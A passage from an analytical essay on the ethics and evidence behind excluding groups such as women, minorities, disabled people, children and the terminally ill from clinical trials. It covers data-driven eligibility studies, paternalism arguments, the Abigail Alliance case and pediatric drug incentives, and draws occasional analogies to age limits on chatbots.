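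Irreversible harm is a good reason for caution, because regulators who learn from a mistake cannot undo the harm to its first victims, such as the children thalidomide injured. But untreated disease can also do permanent damage, so the risk of irreversible harm supports exclusion only when the product is more dangerous than going without it. Almost any harm may be irreversible, so the argument could also be made against almost any product. When permanent injury is a serious possibility, the sensible response is often a careful study in which a few people try the product under close observation before thousands use it at home.

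The last premise, that exclusion does little harm, is sometimes true. A healthy volunteer turned away from a Phase I trial loses almost nothing, and a 15-year-old who cannot use a companion chatbot can try one at 18.

Exclusion does more harm when it also stops researchers from learning about the group. The National Council on Disability says that 90 percent of people with Down syndrome will develop Alzheimer's disease by age 55, yet trials of Alzheimer's drugs have excluded them for decades. There may be a scientific reason, since ordinary memory tests may not measure decline well in people with a lifelong intellectual disability. That would justify a separate trial with suitable tests, but not decades without one, and the exclusion can't be undone for people who developed the disease in the meantime.

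### Whether exclusions protect patients

The most direct test of whether exclusions protect anyone would be to run the same trial twice, once with strict criteria and once with loose ones, and count the injuries. Researchers at Stanford and the drug company Genentech used medical records to simulate something close to this. They chose advanced non-small cell lung cancer, a deadly disease for which eight in ten patients did not qualify for drug trials, according to *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021) from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI).

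Their program, Trial Pathfinder, used the records of 61,094 patients across the country. It imitated completed trials by selecting patients who met a trial's criteria and comparing the survival of those who had received different treatments. Then it changed the criteria and repeated the comparison. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, a review, reports that only about 30 percent of the patients who had received the treatments met the original criteria. When the researchers used the data to relax the criteria, the number of eligible patients doubled, and the pool included more women, older people and members of minorities.

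The treatments worked at least as well in the larger pool. The hazard ratio, which is the death rate among treated patients divided by the rate in the comparison group, fell by 0.05. A lower ratio is better. Some common criteria, such as limits on laboratory test results, barely affected the ratio.

The team found that patients withdrew from trials because of side effects at nearly the same rate whether the eligibility criteria were strict or loose. The criteria also varied among 22 earlier cancer trials, even for the same cancer at the same stage. James Zou, who co-led the work, said that some seemed to have been copied and pasted from previous studies. Researchers who copy an exclusion from one study to the next are not planning to undo it later.

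This is good evidence that trials turned away many patients without making anyone safer, but only for patients whom doctors were already willing to treat. Patients whose doctors judged a treatment too dangerous for them don't appear in the records as having received it. Withdrawals also miss some harm, since a patient can suffer serious side effects and stay in the trial. A limit that looks needless in hindsight may have been reasonable when nobody yet knew what the drug did.

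A study of leukemia trials avoids one of these problems, because it looked at people who had joined trials and turned out to be ineligible. Cleveland Clinic's *A new study offers a path to increased accrual* describes how researchers divided 2,361 patients from 13 studies into groups and compared their serious side effects, remissions and survival. They concluded that trials could relax criteria unrelated to a drug's safety or effectiveness, especially when patients were ineligible because of missing documentation. But missing documents don't make patients more fragile, so we can learn little from this finding about people whom researchers exclude for weak hearts or kidneys.

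Eligibility criteria can also exclude a group without naming it. *Broadening Eligibility Criteria and Diversity among Patients for Cancer Clinical Trials* found that common strict cutoffs would leave 48 percent of cancer patients eligible. The odds of exclusion were about three times as high for patients aged 75 and over as for those under 50, and 1.3 times as high for women as for men.

Reviewers can also ask whether researchers had a good reason for an exclusion. Heirali, Heybati and colleagues (2025) did this in *Eligibility Criteria of Randomized Clinical Trials in Critical Care Medicine* for 75 intensive care trials published in five leading medical journals. Two reviewers independently graded 1,455 exclusion criteria. They counted a criterion as strongly justified if, for example, the treatment would probably harm the patient, and as poorly justified if it rested on a personal characteristic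 with no direct bearing on the condition, the treatment or the results.

Sixty percent of the intensive care trials had at least one poorly justified exclusion, but only 5.4 percent of all the exclusion criteria were poorly justified, and 74.2 percent were strongly justified. A typical trial had 19 criteria. If 5.4 percent of criteria were poorly justified and these were scattered at random, about 65 percent of such trials would contain at least one, so the 60 percent figure mostly reflects the length of the lists.

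More worryingly, 57 of the 75 trials excluded pregnant women, and Heirali and colleagues found the exclusion strongly justified in 19 of them, potentially justified in 19 and poorly justified in 19. Trials also turned away people who did not speak the right language or had no health insurance, neither of which makes a drug more dangerous. For about two-thirds of all the criteria, the trial researchers gave no explanation. Many of these criteria were probably sound, but a patient or a review board would have had to guess the reason.

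Trials also often exclude disabled people without explaining why. The National Council on Disability cites a 2022 review of 97 trial protocols, which set out how researchers will run a study. Of these protocols, 68 percent excluded people with psychiatric disabilities, 42 percent people with cognitive or intellectual disabilities, and 34 percent people with visual disabilities. Only 24 percent of the exclusions had a documented justification. Eighty-five percent of the protocols gave investigators broad discretion over eligibility, so they could turn away a disabled applicant even if no written criterion excluded that person.

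The figures depend heavily on how researchers count. A 2018 study of 338 late-stage trials, which the council also cites, found that 12.4 percent explicitly excluded people with intellectual or developmental disabilities, far below the 42 percent in the later review. Neither figure accounts for people who could not get into the building or onto the scanner, or shows how many of the excluded people the drugs would have harmed. But anyone who defends an exclusion by citing that danger should be able to point to it in the trial's protocol. The federal health department has since amended its disability regulations to specify what federally funded trials must do to include disabled people.

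### Testing the case for access

The access argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A withheld benefit is a loss.
2. Many members of the group will use the product anyway.
3. Results from other people do not reliably transfer to them.
4. Exclusion therefore moves risk from a small, monitored study to a large, unmonitored population.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the first premise, but that premise covers the people the conclusion leaves out. Members of the group who obey the rule lose any benefit the product would have given them, while those who ignore it run a risk nobody has measured.

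Withholding a benefit harms people, and a patient who dies for lack of a treatment is no better off than one who dies of its side effects. But nobody knows whether a product has any benefit until someone tests it. Griffith cited an estimate that only five percent of cancer drugs entering clinical trials win approval, so a patient who cannot get into an early trial usually misses a drug that would have failed. The argument against exclusion is much stronger once a product has helped other people and only the excluded group goes without it.

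Lung cancer again provides good evidence that people excluded from trials still use the products. *ICTIS*, a paper on how inclusive lung cancer trials are, cites a 2021 study by Tang and colleagues of patients aged 65 or over with advanced disease. Poor organ function or general frailty would have kept 53.4 percent of them out of trials. Yet eligible and ineligible patients did not differ significantly in how often they received treatment, so doctors were relying on trial results from healthier patients to treat the ineligible ones.

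This happened because the treatments were already on the market. Before a new drug is approved, hardly anyone outside a trial can get it, so the claim that many people will use it anyway is false at that stage. Chatbots usually have no such waiting period, but restricting them may reduce use even if some people get around the restriction. If half the teenagers a company turns away give up on chatbots, the rule has affected that half, whether it helped or harmed them.

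The evidence on whether trial results apply to other patients is mixed. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* (Orcutt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed 11 important cancer trials from the records of patients in ordinary care. A machine-learning model used facts such as age, weight loss and blood tests to estimate each patient's risk of dying, and the researchers divided the patients for each trial into three equal groups by risk. Overall, the two healthier groups had results similar to the trials'. In the sickest third, median survival on the treatment averaged 62 percent below the trial's figure, and the treatments usually had a smaller advantage over the alternative.

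In one lung cancer trial, the new treatment added 11.4 months to median survival. In the reconstruction, it added 0.4 months for the sickest third of patients and 4 months for the healthiest third. Because even the healthiest third gained much less than patients in the trial, part of the gap must come from something other than the patients' health, such as differences between trial care and ordinary care or flaws in the reconstruction. Sicker people also don't always gain less. When Orcutt and colleagues reconstructed a prostate cancer trial, the sickest third gained 11.7 months and the healthiest third gained nothing, although the estimates for a single trial are uncertain.

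This result is compatible with Trial Pathfinder's finding that many excluded patients would do well on the same drugs, because the two studies divided patients differently. Trial Pathfinder varied the written criteria, one blood test or diagnosis at a time, while Orcutt and colleagues ranked people by their overall outlook. A patient can meet every written criterion and still be among the sickest third. Orcutt and colleagues suggest that doctors may recruit healthier patients whatever the criteria are. If so, loosening the criteria would not be enough to show how a drug works in frail people, and trials would have to recruit such patients deliberately.

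The conclusion of the access argument depends on research exposing fewer people to harmful treatments than open access would. *The Ethics of Clinical Research*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that if doctors simply offered untested treatments to any patient who wanted them, hundreds or thousands of people might take a harmful drug before anyone could be sure it was harmful. A study exposes a small number of people in a planned way, so researchers can notice the harm and stop.

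But the few people who take part in research carry the risk for everyone else. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tested remedies for scurvy on 12 sailors. Two got oranges and lemons and recovered within a week. Lind gave another two sea water, even though he thought it was a bad idea, because he wanted to know whether he was right. An adult may agree to take that kind of risk for the benefit of strangers, but a child cannot, and the Willowbrook researchers showed how badly things can go when adults volunteer children for it. The access argument therefore supports research with strong safeguards. It doesn't support a company lifting its age limit without studying anyone, because that would expose more people to the product without producing any evidence.

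### Protecting people against their will

If the protectionist's premises all hold for a particular woman and she still wants to take part, keeping her out would be paternalism. *Paternalism* (2002), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines this as interfering with people against their will on the ground that they will be better off or safe from harm. Excluding a pregnant woman from a trial for the sake of the fetus is not paternalism toward her, since the aim is to protect someone else. An age limit on a chatbot resembles what Dworkin calls impure paternalism because, like a ban on making cigarettes, it interferes with a company to protect its customers.

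Philosophers distinguish soft from hard paternalism with an example from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

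Joel Feinberg, who did most to develop soft paternalism, thought the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially involuntary, or briefly to find out whether it is. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) contrasts this with an earlier essay by Dworkin, who also accepted restrictions that make a person better able to lead a rationally ordered life. Mill's refusal to let people sell themselves into slavery has a similar basis, since the restriction preserves more freedom than it takes away.

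Mill put the burden of proof on those who object to protecting a child. The Belmont Report likewise accepted that some people need so much protection that they should be excluded from activities that may harm them. Whoever keeps a child out of a study or away from a product does not have to defer to the child's choice, but still has to be right about the child's interests, because exclusion can also be bad for the child. By 16 or so, the young person's own choice carries some weight.

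For a competent adult the burden is reversed, and a disability does not change that. If a man who uses a wheelchair wants to join a trial of a blood-pressure drug, and his condition makes the drug riskier, a soft paternalist would want the researchers to tell him and check that he has understood. After that, only a hard paternalist could keep him out for his own good. *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* explains that Feinberg treated such principles as reasons that always carry some weight but are not always decisive, so even a hard paternalist would need to show that the danger was serious. The man's consent does not oblige researchers to run a reckless study, though, and they can respect his right to take a risk while refusing to give him a drug that would probably kill him.

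An adult in a crisis is a third case. Dworkin suggests that because people know they are prone to depression, everyone would agree in advance to short interventions against suicide, to find out whether the person is ill and try to treat the illness. Soft paternalism also supports this, because despair can make a choice less than voluntary. The intervention is justified only while the person's state of mind is in doubt. This reasoning could support a chatbot that interrupts a conversation about suicide and directs the user to help, but not a permanent ban on everyone who has ever had depression, since most of them are not in crisis on any given day.

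### Abigail Alliance and the right to an untested drug

Terminally ill adults are the hardest case for protectionists. Their circumstances are desperate, but they can often think clearly and may have nothing to gain from waiting. Abigail Burroughs died of head and neck cancer in 2001 after failing to get the experimental drug Erbitux. The Cato Institute (2007), a libertarian think tank, noted that the FDA approved Erbitux for that disease in 2006. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, which asked the FDA to let companies sell some drugs to terminally ill patients right after Phase I trials, when as few as 20 people might have taken them.

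The FDA already let patients with a serious or life-threatening illness and no satisfactory alternative get some drugs that were still in trials, unless it saw no reasonable basis for thinking that the drug worked or judged the added risk unreasonable. The Alliance considered these programs far too small and sued in 2003, claiming a constitutional right of access. A trial court ruled against it, a three-judge appeals panel ruled for it two to one, and in August 2007 the full appeals court in Washington rejected the claim eight to two.

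Griffith wrote for the majority that passing Phase I shows only that a drug is safe enough for more testing, under close supervision and with careful screening of each participant, not that it is safe for general use. He cited several drugs whose dangers emerged later. Larger trials of milrinone, a treatment for severe heart failure, found that it raised mortality by 28 percent. Pfizer stopped a trial of more than 15,000 patients because those on its heart drug torcetrapib were dying at a higher rate than those on a placebo.

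The Alliance argued that if patients may refuse life-saving treatment, they must also be free to try to save their lives with an unapproved drug. Griffith replied that the right to refuse comes from an old rule against forcing treatment on people. It protects them from interference but does not entitle them to a product, especially not one that might kill them. The Alliance also appealed to self-defense, which allows people to take great risks to save their lives. Griffith answered that self-defense covers reasonable and necessary force, and that nobody can know a drug is necessary before knowing whether it works.

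Judge Judith Rogers, in dissent, thought the majority had asked the wrong question. She saw the right at stake as the right to try to save one's own life, which the law has long respected, and the drug as only the means. She thought the court should have recognized that right first and then made the FDA show a compelling reason for limiting it. Because the majority found no fundamental right, the FDA had to show only that its policy was rationally connected to a legitimate aim. Rogers was in effect applying Mill's presumption in favor of the competent adult, and ethically, hers was the better starting point. But the patients should not necessarily have won, since the FDA could have answered that most such drugs fail, that some shorten lives, and that patients cannot judge a risk that nobody has measured.

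The case also shows the difference between two rights that advocates of access often treat as one. The first is a right to be included in testing unless researchers have a reason connected to the study for turning the group away. The second is a right to use a product that nobody has adequately tested. Including a group in testing produces evidence for everyone in it, but letting people use the product outside a trial may reduce that evidence. A dying patient who can buy a drug has less reason to join a trial that might assign her to the comparison treatment, and if enough patients do this, researchers may never find out whether the drug works. So although the access argument about withheld benefits supports the Alliance, the one about evidence counts against it.

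Griffith's ruling does not affect vulnerable people's claim to be included in testing, because that claim does not involve skipping safety checks. A person with Down syndrome might want to join an Alzheimer's trial, for example, or parents might want researchers to study companion chatbots with consenting teenagers, under supervision, before anyone decides whether teenagers should have them.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the Alliance's appeal, according to the docket on Certpool. Griffith had suggested that the patients take their case to Congress, and in 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act. It lets people with life-threatening illnesses who have run out of approved options ask a company for a drug that has completed Phase I. They don't need the FDA's permission, but the company can refuse.

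## What inclusion rules achieved for women and racial minorities

If the access argument is right, a group that researchers leave out should get worse medicine. An FDA guideline kept most women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials from 1977 to 1993. Economists can test the argument by comparing the drugs that companies worked on under the guideline with those they worked on afterward.

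### The drugs that companies did not develop

*Sex, Drugs, and R&D* (Michelman and Msall, 2022) starts with how a company decides whether to keep funding a drug. Small early trials help it judge whether a large, expensive one is worth the risk. The company learns less from these early trials if they enroll only men and the drug treats a disease that mostly affects women. Companies usually left out women past menopause too, because excluding older adults from early trials saved money. A company could therefore pay for extra early trials, or go straight to a large one and risk finding out late that the drug was no good. Both options made drugs for women's diseases more expensive to develop.

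Michelman and Msall used patents for other biomedical inventions, which the guideline did not cover, to estimate what would have happened to drug patents without it. A general loss of interest in women's diseases among inventors should affect both kinds of patent, so if only drug patents fell behind, the guideline is a likely cause. They estimated that the guideline had opened a 14 percent gap between the sexes in drug innovation.

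A more recent summary on Michelman's website omits the 14 percent figure and focuses on what happened after the guideline ended. The share of drug patents with a female focus rose by 1.5 to 2 percentage points, or 38 to 51 percent, which implies an earlier share of only about 4 percent. The economists estimate that 200 to 268 fewer drugs for mainly female diseases entered development during the guideline's 16 years, and that 17 to 58 of them would have won approval, or about one to four a year.

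The weakest part of the argument is the date, because money and attention were already moving toward women's diseases by 1993. Congress also passed the NIH Revitalization Act that year, and in the previous three years NIH had opened an office for research on women's health and begun a huge study of women past menopause. Comparing drugs with other inventions removes the influence of this shift only if it affected both equally, and it may have helped drugs more. There are also many steps between a patent and an approved medicine, which is partly why the estimated range of lost approvals is so wide. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

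The result is also about the harm done by exclusion and provides little evidence about mandates, because the FDA lifted its restriction in 1993 without requiring any company to enroll women.

### Women's enrollment since 1993

By the usual count, women now take part in American drug research about as often as men. *Twenty years and still counting* (Mazure and Jones, 2015) cites a 2001 GAO report which found that women made up 52 percent of participants in the studies behind new drug applications, but only 22 percent in Phase I trials. *Do Female Researchers Increase Female Enrollment in Clinical Trials?* (Gupta, 2022) covers a much wider set of trials, in which women's average share rose from 40 percent in 2003 to 50 percent in 2018.

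An even split is the wrong target for many diseases, though. Most people with migraine are women, so a fair trial of a migraine drug should enroll more women than men. *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs* (Zaaijer and Groen, 2026) therefore compares women's share of the participants in each trial with their share of the people who have the disease. It covers 195 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2023, using the late-stage trials that supported approval. Excluding diseases that affect only one sex left 191 groups of participants.

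In 43.5 percent of these groups, women's share did not differ from the benchmark by more than chance could explain. Women were overrepresented in another 23 percent and underrepresented in 33.5 percent. Zaaijer and Groen combine the first two figures to report that women's enrollment matched or exceeded the benchmark in 67 percent of cases. This is a reasonable way to judge whether trials neglect women, but it counts a trial with too few men as a success. Small trials are also more likely to be counted as matching the benchmark, because a statistical test on a few dozen people can detect only a large shortfall.

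| Disease | Trials | Women's share of patients | Women's share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated urinary tract infection | 8 | 76% | 50% on average |
| Plaque psoriasis | 9 | 54% | about 30% on average |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 3 | 71% | 80% on average |
| Migraine | 9 | 68.5% | 84–89% |
| Osteoporosis | 2 | 82% | 100% |

The shortfalls cluster in a few fields. Eight of the 11 cardiovascular trials (73 percent) enrolled too few women, as did 13 of the 19 trials for autoimmune and inflammatory diseases (68 percent). Eight of those 13 were for plaque psoriasis, so the second figure reflects one skin disease more than autoimmune disease in general.

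Psoriasis is an exception, and the worry behind the 1977 guideline may still be the reason. The common form usually begins between the ages of 16 and 22 in women, and in the thirties in men. Some established treatments cause birth defects, and researchers must complete at least one animal study of fetal development before they enroll women who could become pregnant. Zaaijer and Groen suspect that companies remain cautious about enrolling these women, or that the women themselves stay away.

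The benchmark depends on who gets a diagnosis. Women see doctors more often than men, which can inflate their share of the recorded cases. For heart disease, their recorded share is probably too low, because doctors developed many of the diagnostic criteria by studying men and still miss the disease in women. The shortfall of women in heart trials may therefore be larger than it looks. The study also includes only drugs that won approval, and trials of failed drugs may have enrolled fewer women.

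These data also cannot establish a trend. Zaaijer and Groen found no change over the nine years, but they warn that nine yearly figures are too few to establish that enrollment was stable. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that progress has plateaued, which is a stronger claim than their test supports. Their data also cannot show the effect of the 1993 reforms because they begin 22 years later.

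Two larger reviews give a better view of recent heart research. *Participation of Women in Cardiovascular Trials From 2017 to 2023* (Rivera, Magalong and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,079 trials of heart and metabolic disease. Women made up 41 percent of participants, and their share did not change significantly over the period. *Consideration of sex/gender aspects in cardiovascular clinical trials* (Bley, Mathez and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,593 published trials from 2018 to 2024. The review divided women's share of participants by their share of patients, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares match. The median ratio was 0.77 overall and 0.57 for ischemic heart disease, which causes heart attacks. Women's share of participants rose slightly, but the ratio did not change significantly.

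### How much of the rise the mandate explains

The best evidence that the 1993 Act had an effect is another GAO report, published in 2000. According to Mazure and Jones, the auditors found significant progress at NIH and attributed it to a change in how reviewers scored grant applications. Reviewers now treated the inclusion of women as part of a proposal's scientific merit, so a researcher who left women out could lose the grant. The voluntary 1986 policy had no such penalty.

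But women also made up half of the participants in the trials behind new drug applications. The Act does not cover most of those trials, because companies pay for them, so something other than the mandate must have contributed to women's inclusion.

One possible explanation is the kind of drugs that companies develop. Among the approvals that Zaaijer and Groen studied, treatments for mainly female conditions outnumbered those for mainly male conditions by about 1.5 to 1, with roughly 11 new treatments for breast cancer and four for prostate cancer. A company that tests more drugs for breast cancer will enroll more women even if it doesn't change how it recruits for its other trials.

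Another possible explanation for the rise is that more of the lead researchers were women. Gupta compared trials of the same disease in the same year and found that women's share of participants was about 5 percentage points higher when all the lead researchers were women than when none were. *Gender Diversity of Research Teams and Clinical Trial Enrollment* reports a similar association. But this can explain only a little of the rise. Women's share of lead researchers grew by 10 points between 2005 and 2018, which would raise their share of participants by about half a point (a tenth of Gupta's 5 points), while the actual increase was about 10 points.

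A proper test would compare research under the mandate with similar research outside it, before and after 1993. Nobody can do this well, because NIH kept no accessible enrollment data before the Act, which then applied to all NIH research at once. Gupta cites a review of trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 1994 and 1999 that found no improvement in the balance of men and women. But large trials take years, so many of those must have begun before the rules took effect.

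Recent figures by type of funder are just as hard to interpret. In Rivera and colleagues' review, women made up 47.7 percent of participants in trials sponsored jointly by government and research institutions, but only 6.6 percent in trials sponsored by government alone. The lower figure is weak evidence that the law on government research failed, because it comes from just 49 trials, including those of the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose patients are mostly men.

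### Counting women and studying them

To learn how a drug works in women, researchers have to enroll enough women to get a clear answer and analyze their results separately. Sixteen years after the aspirin trial in male physicians appeared, researchers published a trial that had followed nearly 40,000 women aged 45 and over for 10 years. Aspirin reduced strokes among the women, whereas it may have increased them among the men, and women under 65 did not get the protection against heart disease that the men had. A mixed trial that reported only a combined result could have hidden these differences.

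Hormone treatment after menopause is an even better example of a product that women used before anyone had tested it properly. In the 1970s, according to surveys that Mazure and Jones cite, about a third of the 30 million American women past menopause were taking estrogen, often to prevent heart disease. The evidence for this benefit came from observing women who had chosen to take it. When NIH ran large randomized trials, researchers stopped them early, in 2002 and 2004, because the hormones did not appear to protect the heart and the risks outweighed the benefits. Later researchers have disputed how far those risks apply.

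Most trials cannot show whether a drug works differently in women and men, mainly because they enroll too few people. Suppose a trial is just large enough to detect that a drug works, and half of its participants are women. The estimate for each sex is less precise than the overall estimate because it rests on half as many people, and the difference between the two estimates combines the uncertainty of both. To detect a difference between the sexes as large as the drug's overall effect, the trial would need four times as many people. To detect a difference half that size, it would need 16 times as many. If only a fifth of the participants were women, detecting the larger difference would take just over six times as many people instead of four. Enrolling more women therefore helps, but a trial with equal numbers of women and men would usually still be too small.

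Because of this difficulty, NIH's guidelines required a valid analysis of sex differences only in Phase III trials. Even so, the GAO found in 2000 that researchers did not routinely design studies to allow such an analysis, and that those who did one did not always publish it. About a third of new drug applications to the FDA lacked the results by sex that the 1998 rule required.

More recent heart trials look much the same. Bley and colleagues searched 632 published trials for words such as "sex" and "women." They found that 98.8 percent stated how many participants were women, but only 39.9 percent took sex into account when analyzing the main results, even counting trials that only adjusted for it statistically. Of the trials that reported side effects, 2.6 percent broke them down by sex. The search may have missed analyses published later in separate papers, and reporting did improve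 over the period. Still, trials that enrolled women in proportion to their share of patients were no more likely than others to report thoroughly on sex, which suggests that a rule about enrollment does not by itself lead researchers to analyze results by sex.

The figure for side effects is probably the most worrying, because a wrong dose would show up there. Stephanie Faubion, medical director of The Menopause Society, told The Fuller Project, a news organization that covers women, that medicine still has the problem it had 30 years ago, which is that doctors do not know whether drugs work "the same, better or worse in women than in men."

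Advocates usually illustrate that problem with zolpidem, a sleeping pill sold as Ambien. The FDA approved it in 1992 and in 2013 halved the recommended dose for women, who clear the drug more slowly than men and may still be impaired when they drive the next morning. Gupta notes that only 37 percent of the participants in the approval trial were women, although women report insomnia about one and a half times as often as men.

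Zaaijer and Groen attribute the failure to the analysis, although the usual explanation is that researchers left women out. More than a third of the participants were women, and blood tests on far fewer people can show that one group clears a drug more slowly. The difference became evident only after researchers examined the data separately by sex, which they could have done much earlier.

The number of people injured by the higher dose is also less certain than the story suggests. Gupta mentions more than 700 traffic accidents linked to it. Zaaijer and Groen explain that such crash reports could not isolate the drug's effect, because investigators often did not know how much a driver had taken, when, or with what else. There is good evidence that women had more of the drug in their blood than men, but this does not show that half the dose would have prevented a given crash, and too low a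 dose can leave people with insomnia still unable to sleep.

### Race and the belief that a drug will work

For racial minorities, the case for inclusion depends more on whether doctors and patients trust the results than on differences in how their bodies respond to treatment. *Representation and Extrapolation* (Alsan, Durvasula and colleagues, 2022) starts from a question that medical schools teach doctors to ask about any trial, which is whether the participants were similar enough to their patient. In its model, a doctor thinks that a drug might work differently in different groups, and so learns more about a Black patient from Black participants than from white ones. The doctor therefore judges the drug's value to that patient by both its average benefit in the trial and the share of participants who were Black. Each additional Black participant matters less than the one before, so going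 from almost none to a modest number changes the doctor's mind more than going from many to very many.

They tested this by showing doctors profiles of invented diabetes drugs, modeled on real ones. They randomly and independently varied each drug's effectiveness and the share of Black participants in its trial, then asked how willing the doctors would be to prescribe it. Raising the share of Black participants by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between trials, raised willingness to prescribe by 0.11 standard deviations, about half the effect of an equivalent improvement in effectiveness. Doctors who rarely saw Black patients hardly responded, and the effect grew steeply with the share of Black patients in a doctor's practice.

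A second experiment involved 275 Black and white patients with high blood pressure. All read about a drug tested at two sites with different shares of Black participants, and the stated benefit was the same in both versions. Black patients who saw the more representative trial were 20 percentage points more likely to say that the drug would work as well for them as it had in the trial. This eliminated the gap between Black and white patients. White patients showed no significant change, as the model predicts for people whom trials already represent well.

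These results come from a survey, and as Alsan and colleagues acknowledge, a profile that draws attention to race may make it matter more than it would in a busy clinic. The results have some support, since doctors who responded more strongly also gave more to campaigns for minority participation a few weeks later, and new drugs with more representative trials have higher prescribing rates among Black patients. Neither fact proves that the trials caused the higher rates.

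Separate analyses by race seldom find differences, which is awkward for advocates of inclusion. Alsan and colleagues cite a review of 290 new drug approvals, about 80 percent of which did not report results for Black patients separately. Of those that did, 91.4 percent found no difference in side effects and 98.1 percent found no difference in benefits. If this holds for drugs in general, a doctor who hesitates to prescribe a drug to Black patients because the trial participants were white is withholding a treatment that works.

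There are two reasons not to go quite that far. A trial with few Black participants will usually find no difference whether or not one exists, for the same statistical reason that sex differences are hard to detect. And another review, which included analyses done after drugs went on sale, found differences between racial or ethnic groups for nearly 20 percent of new drugs. Race is also a crude stand-in for the cause of a difference, which may be income, diet or other illnesses. The most plausible reading is that most drugs work about equally well across racial groups, a minority do not, and current trials are poor at distinguishing between them.

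A representative trial can help even when a drug works identically in everyone, because patients who doubt the drug may not take it. But persuading patients to take a drug is different from discovering that a group needs another dose. The zolpidem finding changed what doctors prescribed to women, whereas a finding of no difference between Black and white patients changes only how confident people are in the same prescription.

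### Why the same law produced different results

Alsan and colleagues describe a cycle that a mandate alone does not break. Groups that have gained less from past research expect less from joining a new study, so recruiting their members costs more. Companies and universities then recruit fewer of them, and the resulting evidence gives these groups another reason to doubt that research will benefit them.

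HIV research was a partial exception. HIV and cancer trials both run through large networks with substantial federal funding, so both have had to meet NIH's inclusion rules. Yet Black patients are well represented in HIV trials and poorly represented in cancer trials, relative to both the general population and the people who have the disease. The HIV networks involved affected communities from study design through recruitment, and they placed sites in and around hospitals that serve poor and uninsured patients. The comparison covers only two diseases, and activism may explain part of the difference, since HIV activists had been demanding a place in research since the 1980s. Still, it shows that researchers under the same law can do much better or worse depending on where they look for participants.

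Black people may not be underrepresented in trials that take place entirely in the United States. *Demographic recruitment bias of adults in United States randomized clinical trials* (Buffenstein, Kaneakua and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,977 such trials that began between 2008 and 2019. Black people made up an estimated 17 percent of participants, more than their share of the adult population. Asian Americans made up 1.3 percent, against 5 percent of adults, and Native Americans 0.2 percent, against 1.1 percent. The findings on Black participants may differ from those of Alsan and colleagues partly because this review left out multinational trials, which companies often use to test new drugs. Only 53 percent of the trials reported race, and those may have had more diverse participants than the rest. Over the whole period, no racial group's share changed significantly, while the shares of women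 and Hispanic people rose.

Lawmakers and regulators have since turned to reporting and planning. *Demographic representation in clinical trials for cell-based therapy* explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires researchers with NIH funding to submit results by sex and by race or ethnicity to ClinicalTrials.gov, the public register of trials. This directly addresses analysis, but a subgroup may still be too small for its results to be informative. NIH also continued to require a scientific or ethical justification for excluding anyone because of sex or race.

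The FDA could not require particular levels of minority enrollment. Its 2022 and 2024 guidance introduced diversity action plans, in which companies set out how they will enroll underrepresented groups. The plans came too late to influence most of the trials in Zaaijer and Groen's study, whose last approvals date from 2023, so their effect on enrollment remains unmeasured. In February 2026, the Society for Women's Health Research, an advocacy group, described inclusion as still uneven.

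Paying for participation has a clearer record. In 2000 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, began to cover the costs of taking part in a clinical trial, which made it cheaper for companies to include older patients. Kao and Oostrom (2024), in *Representation in Product Development*, found that trials for diseases common among the elderly then increased by 24 percent compared with trials for diseases of younger people. Companies also widened their entry criteria to admit more older patients, although no one had ordered them to. Older people later used more of the resulting drugs and had fewer adverse events.

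## Children and pregnant women: required studies, paid studies and no studies

Congress has tried to get more drug research on children by paying companies for some studies and requiring others. It has done neither for pregnant women. Comparing the three policies is useful because they apply to the same industry and the same regulator, but the comparison is rough because a study in pregnancy raises problems that a study of ten-year-olds does not.

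### Therapeutic orphans

In the 1950s, doctors often gave premature babies antibiotics to prevent infection. One of these, chloramphenicol, worked well in adults, and doctors scaled the dose down to a baby's weight. But a newborn's liver cannot yet break the drug down properly, and its kidneys clear it slowly, so the drug built up in the blood over several days. The babies' bellies swelled, their skin turned gray, and many died as their circulation failed.

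Premature babies often died even without chloramphenicol, so doctors could easily blame infection for the deaths it caused. Three doctors in Los Angeles, Burns, Hodgman and Cass, identified the cause by comparing premature babies who received chloramphenicol with others who received different antibiotics or none. In 1959 they reported that more than half of the babies on chloramphenicol had died, compared with fewer than one in five of the rest. The study exposed babies to a lethal dose, but doctors elsewhere were already giving the drug as ordinary care, without a comparison group that could have revealed the harm.

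A few years later the pediatrician Harry Shirkey began calling children "therapeutic orphans." Companies that had tested a drug only in adults complied with the 1962 drug law by adding to the label a warning against using it in children or a statement that too little was known to recommend a dose. This protected the companies from blame, but doctors treating a sick child still had to guess a dose or withhold the drug.

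According to a timeline in the FDA's *Advancing Medicines for Children* (2025), the agency decided in 1979 that companies had to run trials in children before putting pediatric information on a label. The rule kept unsupported doses off labels, but a company could comply by running no trials in children and leaving pediatric information off the label. The FDA estimates that before 1997, more than 80 percent of approved drugs had no label information specific to children.

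### Paying for studies

In 1997 Congress offered companies a reward for studying their drugs in children, which it renewed in 2002 as the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act (BPCA). The FDA sends a company a written request for particular studies, which the company can decline. If it carries out the studies as requested, it gets six more months of market exclusivity, during which the FDA will not approve a generic copy. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Safe and Effective Drugs for Children* (2017) explains that the six months start when the drug's other exclusivity runs out and cover every form of the drug, including forms that only adults take. The company earns the reward even if the drug turns out not to work in children.

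The size of the reward therefore depends on how well the drug sells, mostly to adults. Six months of protection for a drug with sales of $2 billion a year could bring in close to $1 billion, far more than most pediatric studies cost. For a drug with sales of $20 million a year, the extra revenue might not cover the trials. So companies have the strongest reason to study the drugs that earn the most, which are not always the ones children need. The government spends nothing directly, but patients and insurers pay the brand-name price for another six months.

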